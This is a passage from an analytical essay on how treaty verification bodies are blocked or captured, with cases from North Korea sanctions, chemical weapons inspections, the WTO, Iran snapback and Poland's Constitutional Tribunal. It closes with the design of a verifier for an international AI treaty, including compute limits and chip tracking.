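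The UN General Assembly, which also has no veto, provided another way to bypass the Council. In December 2016 it set up a body to collect evidence on crimes in Syria for future trials, and the OPCW decision requires the staff to give that body their information. Preserving evidence means courts can still impose penalties after a political body has refused to act.

### North Korea: a panel with a yearly vote

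From 2009, a panel of eight experts appointed by the Secretary-General tracked North Korea's sanctions evasion for the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The sanctions had no end date, but the panel needed a new mandate every year, and for 14 years the Council renewed it unanimously. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April.

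The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* summarises the debate. Russia's representative said the panel had become a "weapon" of the West that printed biased information and relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. He also said the sanctions were out of date, hurt ordinary North Koreans and contained no provision for changing them. The American representative said Russia had vetoed the extension because the panel had started reporting on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera "to avoid being caught red-handed".

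Russia had an obvious motive, since several governments accused it of using North Korean munitions in Ukraine. But it was right that the sanctions were hard to end. Lifting them takes nine votes and no veto, so the United States alone can keep them in place indefinitely. Russia proposed instead that the sanctions expire after a year unless the Council renewed them, which would have let Russia alone end them. Each side wanted the default that favored it. A fairer rule would let sanctions lapse unless nine members voted to continue them, with no veto. The permanent members are unlikely to accept that for the Security Council, but a new treaty doesn't have to give anyone a veto.

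In October 2024, the United States and ten of its partners, including South Korea and Japan, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. Russia is not a member, so it cannot stop the team. But the team is less independent than the panel, which included Russian and Chinese experts who could object to a weak accusation from the inside. Nobody on the new team has a reason to defend North Korea, and its evidence comes from its members' governments and published sources. Anyone who suspects a rival of inventing breaches should therefore give the team's accusations less weight than the panel's, unless others can check the evidence.

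The team has adopted one good safeguard. Before publishing its report on North Korean workers abroad, it notified 35 countries, and it printed replies that contained new information. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 people were working abroad in breach of the sanctions, nearly all of them in China and Russia. The range is wide, but publishing it instead of the top figure alone suggests that the team did not aim only to accuse.

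The reports have had some effect. In October 2026 the 11 states and the EU cited the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But those sanctions come from governments that were already hostile to North Korea, and most of the workers are in countries that ignore the team. The 11 states seem to regard the team as second best to the panel. Their September statement, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), asks the Security Council to bring back the panel in its old form.

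### Challenge inspections: a strong rule that nobody uses

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, and can do so only if three quarters of its 41 members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 votes, so any 11 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, has the opposite default. An inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 council members, so 22 can prevent one by withholding theirs.

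No government is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Syria was the obvious candidate. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks there during the civil war and attributed about 98% of them to Assad's forces.

Governments have reasons not to request an inspection. One government has to make the request in its own name, and it may have to reveal intelligence to justify it. If the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused government can claim that it has been cleared. In Syria, inspectors would also have had to cross a war zone, often to look for chlorine, which has ordinary uses, so finding it in a warehouse would have proved little. A government with other ways to punish Syria, such as the airstrikes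 the United States carried out in 2017 and 2018, may not have thought a request worth the trouble.

A default in favour of action takes effect only once somebody starts the procedure. A new treaty could let the head of the verifier, as well as governments, start it, with the same three-quarters vote as a check on abuse. The IAEA's Director General already has something close to this power, and Hans Blix used it in 1993 when he demanded a special inspection in North Korea.

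### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Since 1995, a WTO ruling has stood unless every member rejects it, a rule known as reverse consensus. Under the WTO's predecessor, the GATT, adopting a ruling required consensus, so the losing government could block it.

The dispute over the European Community's banana import rules went through both systems. A GATT panel found against the rules in 1994, and the Community blocked the report. The United States and several Latin American countries then took the dispute to the WTO, which in September 1997 adopted a ruling against largely the same rules that the Community could not block. When the Community's new rules still fell short, the United States asked to retaliate against $520 million of European trade a year. Retaliation also goes ahead unless all members object, but the target can ask arbitrators to check the amount. The arbitrators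 cut it to $191.4 million, which the WTO authorised in April 1999.

WTO members have never rejected a ruling by consensus. Governments that wanted to escape a ruling had to stop it before adoption, which became possible once the Appellate Body lost its quorum.

Trade rulings are also easier to enforce than arms-control findings because the winning state can impose the penalty itself, by raising tariffs, without help from other governments. A state that has found a neighbour's secret weapons plant may need many countries to stop trading with that neighbour before the penalty hurts.

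### Snapback against Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran, and Western governments wanted to be able to restore them without Russian or Chinese consent. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, made this possible by having the Council vote on continuing the sanctions relief rather than on restoring sanctions. A party to the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council votes within 30 days on a draft that would continue the relief. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return (UN News, 2025).

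The draft would keep Iran's sanctions relief in place, so a Russian veto would not help Iran, while Britain, France or the United States could each end the relief with a veto. This applies only if the notification is valid. The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a party to it. The Council's president took no action, and almost every other government carried on as if nothing had changed.

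France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback mechanism again on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a draft to continue sanctions relief for Iran. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained, so Britain and France did not need their vetoes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later a Chinese and Russian draft to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

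Snapback took 30 days to turn an accusation into sanctions, while the IAEA Board took fifteen months just to pass on its own finding. But enforcement still depended on ordinary Council decisions, where the default was inaction. The sanctions committee never got a chair. In April 2026 the UN Secretariat proposed eight experts for a monitoring panel, and Russia and China rejected them all, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). On 17 September, before any expert had started work, the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. The vote was 11 to 2, with two abstentions. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to do the monitoring (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

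Russia, China and Iran say there is nothing to monitor. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* describes a letter of 2 December 2026 in which Iran's mission argued that Resolution 2231 and everything under it expired on 18 October 2025. Britain and the United States regard the sanctions as binding on every UN member, so an Iranian company can be under UN sanctions in London but not in Moscow.

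Drafters could have avoided some of this by giving the later steps the same default. The experts' mandate could last as long as the sanctions do, the Secretary-General's nominees could take their seats unless a majority objected, and the chair could rotate if members failed to choose one. These changes would not make Russia or China enforce sanctions they reject, but they would give other governments an official account of who was breaking the sanctions.

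### When the accuser is wrong

Russia objected to snapback partly because of who had used it. Its representative called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal, and in March 2026 he argued that they had lost the right to complain, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. China blamed the American withdrawal in 2018 for the whole crisis. The fairness argument is serious, since Iran began exceeding the deal's limits only in 2019, after Washington had reimposed its own sanctions. A treaty could bar a party in breach from triggering penalties, but then someone would have to decide who is in breach, and an accused state could use that question to stall.

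Britain's representative said that the procedure required only a notification of what a party "believes constitutes" significant non-performance. No verifier had to confirm it. In 2025 the facts supported the accusation against Iran, because IAEA reports had recorded it exceeding the deal's limits. But Britain, France or, before 2018, the United States could have restored sanctions on a compliant Iran by accusing it and then vetoing continued sanctions relief.

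Requiring a verifier's finding would remove that danger only if nobody had captured the verifier. In the earlier invented example, where a rival has a 25% chance of controlling the verifier, 230 of the 400 breach reports accuse innocent states. What happens to those states depends on the step that follows a report. The table assumes that allies shield half of the accused, whether guilty or not, and that a confirming body is honest, checks the evidence from scratch and is as accurate as an honest verifier.

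| What follows a breach report | Violators penalised (of 200) | Innocent states penalised (of 800) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The penalty is automatic | 170 | 230 |
| An ally can veto the penalty | 85 | 115 |
| A second body must confirm the breach | 136 | about 12 |

The veto halves the number of mistaken penalties, but it also halves the number of deserved ones, so a penalised state is no more likely to be guilty than before. It protects a wrongly accused state only if that state has an ally willing to use the veto on its behalf, though defenders sometimes present it as a protection against false accusations, as Syria's ambassador did in 2017 when he recalled the invasion of Iraq.

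Requiring a second body to confirm a finding removes most of the mistakes but lets 34 more violators escape. As with two verifiers that must agree, the inspected party can then block a penalty by capturing only one body. Paralysing the second body should not have the same effect, so the treaty can set a deadline after which the finding stands unless the second body has overturned it. The WTO set no such default for appeals.

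A short review period costs less than a second body, but its value depends on the reviewers. The 30-day period gave Iran time to answer, and the Europeans offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to negotiations. But most of the governments that voted at the end had already taken sides at the beginning. A review works better when the accused can bring new evidence to people with no stake in the result, and when inspectors secure the site meanwhile. Decisions should be slower when a mistake would do more harm. An unjustified inspection takes up a few days and may expose some of the host's secrets, so 12 hours to stop one is reasonable, but unjustified sanctions can ruin companies and families that had nothing to do with the dispute.

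Graduated penalties let a treaty act quickly without relying entirely on one report. In the earlier deterrence example, with a penalty of 10, cheating is worthwhile if vetoes block half of all penalties. If part of the penalty is automatic and only the rest needs the vote, cheating stops being worthwhile once the automatic part exceeds 2.5, or about 3.3 when the risk of false alarms is counted. In this example, the heaviest measures can therefore wait for confirmation.

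The automatic penalty should be one that members can reverse, such as suspending a state's vote, as the IAEA does with members in arrears, or suspending its purchases of controlled equipment. A rich state might accept a mild penalty and breach the treaty anyway, so the next step has to be credible as well.

Penalties also need a way to end. UN sanctions without an expiry date leave a state that has stopped cheating, or never cheated, dependent on its accusers to lift them. A treaty could instead make each penalty lapse after a year unless the verifier confirmed that the breach was continuing, or certified that it could not check because the state kept inspectors out.

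## Recognising a captured body and restoring it

If a penalty lasts only while a verifier keeps confirming the breach, it is as reliable as the verifier. The other parties therefore need a way to tell whether an interested party controls the verifier, and a way to restore it if one does. For example, two European courts decided that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not a lawfully established court. Since late 2023, a new government has been trying to restore it, sometimes by methods that resemble those used to capture it.

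### Five checks and how they mislead

Outsiders can rarely see who tells a body what to conclude, but they can check five things:

1. How its members took office.
2. Who can remove them.
3. Whether it has stopped finding against the party suspected of controlling it.
4. Whether its members still dissent in public.
5. Whether outside bodies reach the same results from the same evidence.

Irregular appointments are the easiest sign of capture to document. In December 2015 three people took seats on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal to which the previous Sejm had already validly elected judges. But an irregularly appointed judge may still rule honestly, and a captor may not need irregular appointments. By February 2022 Sejms led by Law and Justice had elected all 15 judges, and only three of the seats were in dispute. It therefore also helps to count how many members owe their seats to one party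 or a group of allies.

The rule that only the Tribunal itself can discipline its judges protects honest judges from politicians, but it also protects a captor's appointees once the captor has filled the court. A recent mass dismissal, like El Salvador's in 2021, is better evidence of capture than the written rules on removal, although a dismissal can also be an attempt to undo capture.

A lack of adverse findings means little unless one knows which party's conduct to look at. After the change of government in December 2023, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the new majority's plan to reform it. Opposing the people in power could have made it look independent, but the party that had chosen its judges was now in opposition. Findings may also stop because a party has started to comply, or because the body has stopped working. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, who now runs the Tribunal, said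 that it had decided no citizen's constitutional complaint in 2026 under her predecessor, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026). She is his rival, but if she is right, that looks at least as much like paralysis as capture.

A more telling comparison is between two rulings on the same question. In December 2015 the Tribunal held that the president had a duty to swear in validly elected judges. In May 2026, when the president's political allies had chosen most of its sitting judges, it held that the president had no such duty. The cases were not identical, because a new act had come into force in between, but the later ruling suited those allies.

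A captured body can still have dissenters. Two of 14 judges dissented from the most notorious ruling of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, in October 2021, and two of five dissented in May 2026. A captor needs only a majority, and a few dissenters make the body look healthy. How judges are chosen for each panel matters more than whether any of them dissent, and the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw has complained to prosecutors that someone at the Tribunal manipulated that choice. A lack of dissent doesn't prove capture either. No member of the IAEA Board voted against the 2003 finding on North Korea, because the facts were plain.

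Agreement with outsiders is usually the best check, since a captor would have to control them as well. It fails when the outsiders share a bias or a source, as UNSCOM's three intelligence partners did. Outside reports can also lead a reader to count one fact twice. Suppose a reader puts the chance of capture at 20%, and irregular appointments are six times as common in captured bodies as in honest ones. Learning of such appointments raises the chance to 60%. If an outside inspectorate then contradicts the body's findings, and that happens five times as often to captured bodies, the chance rises to 88%. But if the outsiders only confirm that the appointments were irregular, the chance should stay near 60%.

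### Why a captured body cannot clear itself

A body's claim to be independent does not show that it is, because a captured body would say the same. Wojciech Sadurski, a constitutional lawyer, made a related point in Verfassungsblog's *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (2025) about the Tribunal's ruling against a bill to reform it. President Duda had sent the bill to the Tribunal itself, against the principle that nobody may judge their own case. The bill may well have had flaws, but the ruling was no evidence of them, because a captured court would have struck down a perfect bill too.

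A captured body can also try to stop others from checking. On 14 July 2021 the Tribunal refused to be bound by the EU Court of Justice's interim orders on Polish courts. On 7 October, in a case brought by the prime minister, it declared parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, incompatible with Poland's constitution. It also denied Polish judges the power to examine whether other judges had been lawfully appointed. A constitutional court can reasonably ask whether the EU has exceeded the powers Poland gave it, and the Tribunal argued that it had. But the ruling protected the governing party's other judicial appointments, and judges in the three disputed seats took part in it.

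El Salvador's replacement Chamber went further and ruled that nobody could challenge the Assembly's dismissals in court. Civil society groups took the case of two dismissed magistrates, Sergio Avilés and Carlos Sánchez, to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. According to El Salvador Now's *IACHR* (2025), the government answered that the magistrates had not first used the remedies available at home, as international complaints normally require. It also said that their rulings were a fraud against the constitution because they had revived repealed laws and interfered in health policy during the pandemic.

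On 2 September 2025 the Commission admitted the case, reasoning that an appeal to the new Chamber would have been ineffective because of its judges' "predictable lack of objectivity". Those judges owed their seats to the dismissals they would have reviewed. The Commission did not have to find any of them dishonest, which makes this rule convenient for a treaty to copy.

The decision, which came four years after the petition, concerned only admissibility, so the Commission still has to decide whether the dismissals violated the magistrates' rights. If it finds that they did and El Salvador ignores its recommendations, the case can go to the Inter-American Court, whose judgments are binding. The petition also shows how a removal can look voluntary on paper. It says Sánchez resigned because he believed officials knew that his only daughter was gravely ill in hospital.

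### What the European courts decided

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the Tribunal first, in *Xero Flor v. Poland*, on 7 May 2021. Xero Flor, a company, had complained that one of the judges in its case was Mariusz Muszyński, who held one of the three disputed seats. The court held that his election was unlawful, so the company had been denied a hearing before a tribunal established by law. The ruling did not require proof that Muszyński had obeyed anyone.

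The EU's Court of Justice followed on 18 December 2025 in *Commission v. Poland* (C-448/23), holding that the two 2021 rulings had violated the right to effective judicial protection and the primacy of EU law. A national court that suspects the EU has overstepped its powers must refer the question to the Court of Justice and cannot settle it alone. The Court agreed with Strasbourg that the three judges had been irregularly appointed, and found the same of the Tribunal's former president, Julia Przyłębska. Poland's constitution requires a majority of the judges to support the candidates for president, but only six of 14 had voted. Three of those six were the irregularly appointed judges, and without them she could not have received the five votes that the law required.

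Law and Justice could fairly object that the Court of Justice was judging its own case when it condemned rulings that denied its authority. That objection doesn't apply to the appointments, because the European Court of Human Rights had reached the same conclusion about them without relying on EU law. Sadurski expected the party to argue as well that the EU has no say over the make-up of a national court. He answered that a court's structure is a national matter but its independence is not, since Poland accepted that value when it joined the EU.

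Neither court could remove judges from the Tribunal. Muszyński stayed until his term ended in December 2024, three and a half years after *Xero Flor*. By the time the Court of Justice ruled, Przyłębska had also left, and Poland's new government agreed with the case against Poland. The European Commission can ask for financial penalties if Poland doesn't comply, but the government could not change the law without the signature of a president from the opposing political camp, and fining the government would not have changed his mind.

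### Ignoring the Tribunal

Donald Tusk's coalition, which took office in December 2023, first tried to make the Tribunal irrelevant. According to Wójcik, in *Kisilowski*, the coalition left vacant seats unfilled and stopped publishing the Tribunal's decisions while it tried to reform the Tribunal by statute. By May 2026 the government had refused to carry out more than 70 rulings, according to Bogdan Święczkowski, Przyłębska's successor.

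*The rule of law a la carte*, from the conservative advocacy group ECLJ, calls this systematic obstruction. In 2016 Beata Szydło's government had also refused to publish a judgment, on the ground that the court had sat improperly. Tusk's ministers had better grounds, since by then the European Court of Human Rights had found that one of the judges was unlawfully elected. But they were still deciding for themselves which rulings counted, and the next government could do the same.

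The Venice Commission offered a more careful method in December 2024. According to ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?*, it advised Poland to publish the rulings of improperly composed panels, with notes on their legal status where needed. Removing every sitting judge would breach European standards, but Poland could remove those elected to seats that were already full.

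### The oath, again

In 2026 the coalition changed course and began to fill the vacancies. The president was now Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Law and Justice.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 March | The Sejm elects six judges |
| 1 April | Nawrocki swears in two of them |
| 9 April | The other four take the oath in parliament; Święczkowski refuses to admit them |
| Early May | The Strasbourg court orders the Tribunal to accept the four; the Tribunal refuses |
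| 12 May | The Tribunal rules that the president need not administer the oath |
| July | Nawrocki swears in a seventh judge |
| 4 September | The Sejm elects an eighth, Maciej Berek; Nawrocki delays |
| 13 October | The Venice Commission publishes its opinion |
| 30 October | Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the four, suspends Święczkowski for a month |
| 26 November | A disciplinary panel suspends him for 12 months |

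Nawrocki said that there were doubts about the legality of the March elections. Polskie Radio's *Polish president says planned swearing-in of four constitutional judges in parliament* (2026) reported his office's argument that no other ceremony could replace an oath taken before the president. Former president Duda, who had refused to swear in any of the five judges elected in October 2015, said that parliament's choice bound the president but that judges still had to take the oath before him.

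The Tribunal's May ruling came from a case Law and Justice MPs had brought in February, before the Sejm had elected anyone. According to Notes from Poland (2026), the judges dropped all of the MPs' other complaints. On the oath, they held that the act did not oblige the president to administer it and that judges must take it in his physical presence. Święczkowski added that presidents should normally administer it, but that extraordinary situations might arise. The government ignored the Tribunal, which was by then ignoring Strasbourg. The government argued that the constitution lets parliament choose the judges and that an unlawfully composed court had issued no ruling.

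The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the powers of the President* (2026) mostly supported the government. According to TVN24's *Jest opinia Komisji Weneckiej w sprawie ślubowania sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*, the Commission held, as it had in 2016, that the president's part in the oath is ceremonial. It said he should accept oaths promptly and not claim a right to check the judges' election. If he refuses or delays, judges should be able to take the oath without him, provided they use the prescribed form, someone properly verifies the act, and the president receives the oath. The four judges seem to have come close to meeting these conditions, since they swore before a notary and sent Nawrocki their oaths in writing.

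The opinion is not binding, and it did not resolve one reasonable complaint from the president, whose office doubted that Berek had the ten years of legal practice the law requires. Somebody ought to be able to check that, but if the president cannot, the only court left is the Tribunal, whose membership is in dispute.

### The suspension of 30 October

Korwin-Piotrowska relied on a rule for ordinary courts that lets a court's president or the justice minister suspend a judge for up to 30 days until a disciplinary court decides. She claimed the president's powers as the longest-serving judge. In the order, quoted in TVN24's *Kryzys w Trybunale. Helsińska Fundacja Praw Człowieka zabrała głos*, she reasoned that a president cannot suspend himself and that the power to suspend him cannot depend on his permission. She also invoked a state of "higher constitutional necessity", because the Tribunal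 couldn't function while Święczkowski kept elected judges out. She suspended his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, as well.

Her point about self-discipline is a good one, since no one can discipline the head of a body without a substitute to act in the head's place. The Helsinki Foundation doubted the rest, although it agreed that the president had no right to block the judges. It pointed out that the longest-serving judge stands in only when the presidency is vacant or the president is unable to name a deputy, and neither was true. It said that appealing to necessity amounted to admitting that there was no clear legal basis. In Rzeczpospolita's *RPO o aferze wokół TK*, Poland's ombudsman, Sylwia Gregorczyk-Abram, agreed that no such legal concept exists, though she understood why the judges had resorted to it.

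The Foundation also feared the precedent, because a later Sejm could elect somebody with a long judicial career who could then suspend the leadership and take over. Korwin-Piotrowska had been elected only seven months earlier and had never been allowed to hear a case, so her seniority must have come from other courts.

Rzeczpospolita's *Fala odejść z rady Helsińskiej Fundacji Praw Człowieka* reports that six of the eight members of the Foundation's council resigned over the statement, among them Sadurski and Andrzej Rzepliński, who had led the Tribunal's resistance in 2016. Another, Hanna Machińska, said the legal basis had been clear. The Foundation's president, Maciej Nowicki, answered that the Foundation had to apply the same standard to everyone.

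Police then controlled the entrance. Jarosław Wyrembak, who holds one of the disputed seats, told the partisan newspaper Magyar Nemzet that people could enter only through a gate supervised by the prime minister's office (*Kivéreztetés és rendőrkordon a lengyel Alkotmánybíróságnál*, 2026). He has a stake in the dispute, but if he is right, the executive decides who reaches the court, as it did in San Salvador in 2021.

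Święczkowski's case then went to a disciplinary panel of three, which the judges had drawn by lot. The current Sejm had elected all three members. If the draw covered the 12 judges left after setting aside the two accused and the disciplinary prosecutor, and the current Sejm had elected eight of those 12, such a panel would come up about one time in four, so the draw may well have been fair. The panel was still not impartial, because Święczkowski had kept two of its members out of the Tribunal and had started disciplinary proceedings against the third. His lawyers asked all three to step aside, and RMF24's *Jest decyzja ws. Święczkowskiego. Sąd dyscyplinarny TK poinformował* reports that Berek, whom he had also kept out, rejected the request.

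The panel upheld the October order and suspended Święczkowski for a year. Besides the exclusion of the judges, it cited his failure to get a 2027 budget adopted in time and a backlog of about 1,100 cases, according to TVN24's *Sąd dyscyplinarny zdecydował w sprawie Bogdana Święczkowskiego* (2026). His lawyers argued that at least two panel members had never taken a valid oath, and that he could not have admitted the judges while an application to settle the dispute over the president's powers was pending.

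Interia's *Święczkowski reaguje po decyzji Sądu Dyscyplinarnego TK* quotes Święczkowski's reply that first-year law students learn that nobody may judge their own case. He was right, although his own Tribunal had ignored the principle when it ruled on its own reform. A better panel was probably impossible because the Tribunal had no neutral member left. Eight judges belonged to the new group, and the other seven had publicly called the events of 30 October entirely unlawful.

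The Strasbourg order and the Venice opinion both supported admitting judges elected by the Sejm, which favours the new judges' claim to their seats, but neither dealt with the suspension. Święczkowski has since turned to the Strasbourg court, whose authority his Tribunal rejected in May.

### Two leaderships and an uncertain body of rulings

By early December both sides claimed to run the Tribunal. Fronda's *Korwin-Piotrowska twierdzi, że zwołała ZO. Mocna riposta!* (2026) reported that Korwin-Piotrowska had announced a general assembly for 17 December and that Sochański denied anyone had called one. Nawrocki reportedly intends to treat the Tribunal's rulings as void and veto bills he dislikes instead of referring them to it.

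The status of old rulings already limits what the new judges can do. After President Nawrocki vetoed two bills liberalising abortion, the Sejm's speaker decided to ask Poland's Constitutional Tribunal to reconsider its restrictive 2020 ruling. In Rzeczpospolita's *Trybunał Konstytucyjny dodatkową izbą parlamentu. Eksperci o omijaniu prezydenta*, Stanisław Biernat, a former vice-president of the Tribunal, says that only a full bench can depart from a full-bench ruling. A full bench requires 11 judges, and only eight are taking part. A July 2025 ruling abolished that minimum, but Biernat doubts that it binds anyone, because judges in disputed seats took part. The new bench would benefit from treating the July 2025 ruling as valid, so there is good reason for someone else to decide whether it is.

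The five checks also apply to the new bench. One coalition elected all eight judges and openly hopes they will give it what the president's veto denies it. In the judges' favour, Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reports that they voted on 4 December to assign waiting cases alphabetically. That limits the chair's power to choose panels, though the choice matters less while all the judges taking part come from the same side.

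The Helsinki Foundation prefers a "constitutional reset", designed by the lawyer Tomasz Zalasiński for the Batory Foundation, a Polish civil society organisation. A constitutional amendment would end every judge's term. The Sejm would then choose seven judges, the Senate five and the president three, as OKO.press' *„Wątpliwe podstawy prawne”. Helsińska Fundacja Praw Człowieka o kryzysie w TK* (2026) explains. The judges shut out in 2015 and 2026 could stand again. No single institution could choose a majority, but a single party could if it held all three, as Law and Justice did from 2015 to 2019. The Venice Commission's 2024 objection also applies to ending every term, though an amendment that both camps supported would be less like a purge than a reform by one side would be.

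### Writing the rules for repair in advance

A treaty should name an outside referee for disputes over who belongs to the verifier and whether an interested party controls it. The authority that appoints the verifier's members should not appoint the referee's. Complainants should be able to go to the referee without first asking the verifier to judge itself, and verifier members whose seats are in dispute should not vote on them. The treaty should also set deadlines for rulings, because the Court of Justice did not rule on the 2015 appointments until ten years later.

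A referee's decision should be fast, but it should also take effect without the cooperation of the people it is directed against. The Strasbourg court ordered the Tribunal to admit the four judges within a month of their oath, and nothing happened, because the order relied on the Tribunal to carry it out. If a referee finds that a person doesn't hold a seat, reports that depend on that person's vote should lose their effect under the treaty from that day. Treaty parties can apply such a rule more easily than Poles can, because each government decides for itself which reports to act on, while citizens live under one set of courts.

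The treaty should also settle what happens to earlier findings, because voiding them all would reward violators whom the captured body had correctly condemned, and keeping them all would preserve the false ones. Findings that went against the captor can stand, since any bias probably ran the other way, and those that favoured it need checking first. In the earlier invented example, captured verifiers issued 500 clean reports that hid 100 breaches. Re-inspecting 500 sites would be expensive, so the restored body would start with the most dangerous ones. It can reassess many of the rest from stored samples and records if the treaty requires somebody outside the verifier to keep copies. Until then, every report should stay public with a note on its status.

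Restoring a captured verifier should normally mean replacing only the members who were improperly appointed. Replacing everyone gives whoever manages the process the same control over the body that the original captor gained. If the referee finds that full replacement is necessary, the treaty should already specify who appoints the new members and how to stagger their first terms. Length of service at the verifier is a safer criterion for choosing an interim head than a long career elsewhere.

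Accused states will misuse any such procedure, since claiming that the verifier is captured is an obvious way to resist a finding of breach. The finding should therefore remain in force while the referee considers the claim, but it should carry only reversible penalties during that time, in case a rival really has captured the verifier. No rule can fully prevent the referee from being captured too, but a captor would need to control both bodies, which different authorities appoint.

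These rules are much easier to agree on before anyone knows who will need them. Rzeczpospolita's *Kto blokuje kompromis ws. TK?* reports that two of Poland's governing parties now consider the dispute over the Tribunal closed, while a third is still looking for votes for a reset. Law and Justice's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, has opposed the reset talks and demanded a change of government. Each side can now work out which judges it would gain or lose, which was impossible when the constitution was written.

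## Designing a verification body for an AI treaty

Negotiators of an AI treaty could still agree on such rules without knowing whom the rules would favour. As of December 2026, no treaty gives an inspectorate the power to find that a state has broken a limit on AI.

### Where the talks stand

The closest governments have come to proposing a verification body for AI is a non-binding statement. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for control of frontier AI models, the most advanced ones. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it. It urges UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The call creates no agency and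 names no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). "Enable verification" is also loose, since an institution could do that by lending governments a laboratory, without judging whether any state had complied.

In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, agreed in Shanghai to set up a different body there, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Greek publication Infocom lists the organization's aims as international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but does not list inspections.

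The American government opposes a global regulator. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). When the Security Council discussed AI the next day, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked it for evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulatory frameworks.

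Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington on 24 September and again in Shenzhen in November. After the second meeting, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

### What the inspectors would check

Two published drafts are detailed enough to read as treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt led by the United States and China. The institute argues that AI far smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts a new International Superintelligence Agency in charge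 instead. The two drafts share much of their wording, so comparing them shows how the choice of who is in charge affects a treaty. They are useful even to readers who doubt the extinction argument, because a milder treaty would face the same problems of control.

Inspectors would start with chips. Each government would declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and move it to a registered site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Inside data centres, they could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and re-run some of the declared computations to check the operator's records.

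Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and require notice and approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s running at full speed could break the notice and approval rule in about a week, but would need about two years to break the ban.

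The agency could also test finished models and use the results to adjust the limits. Both drafts also restrict research into better training methods, which inspectors would check partly by interviewing researchers. Compliance with this restriction is much harder to verify than the number of chips.

### Why capture would be easier than in nuclear inspection

The parties with the most to hide from an AI verifier would also have the most power over it. The United States and China are home to most frontier AI development, so the verifier would spend much of its time inspecting the two governments it depended on most for money and political support. The IAEA, by contrast, inspects many states, and an inspected state on its Board has one vote in 35.

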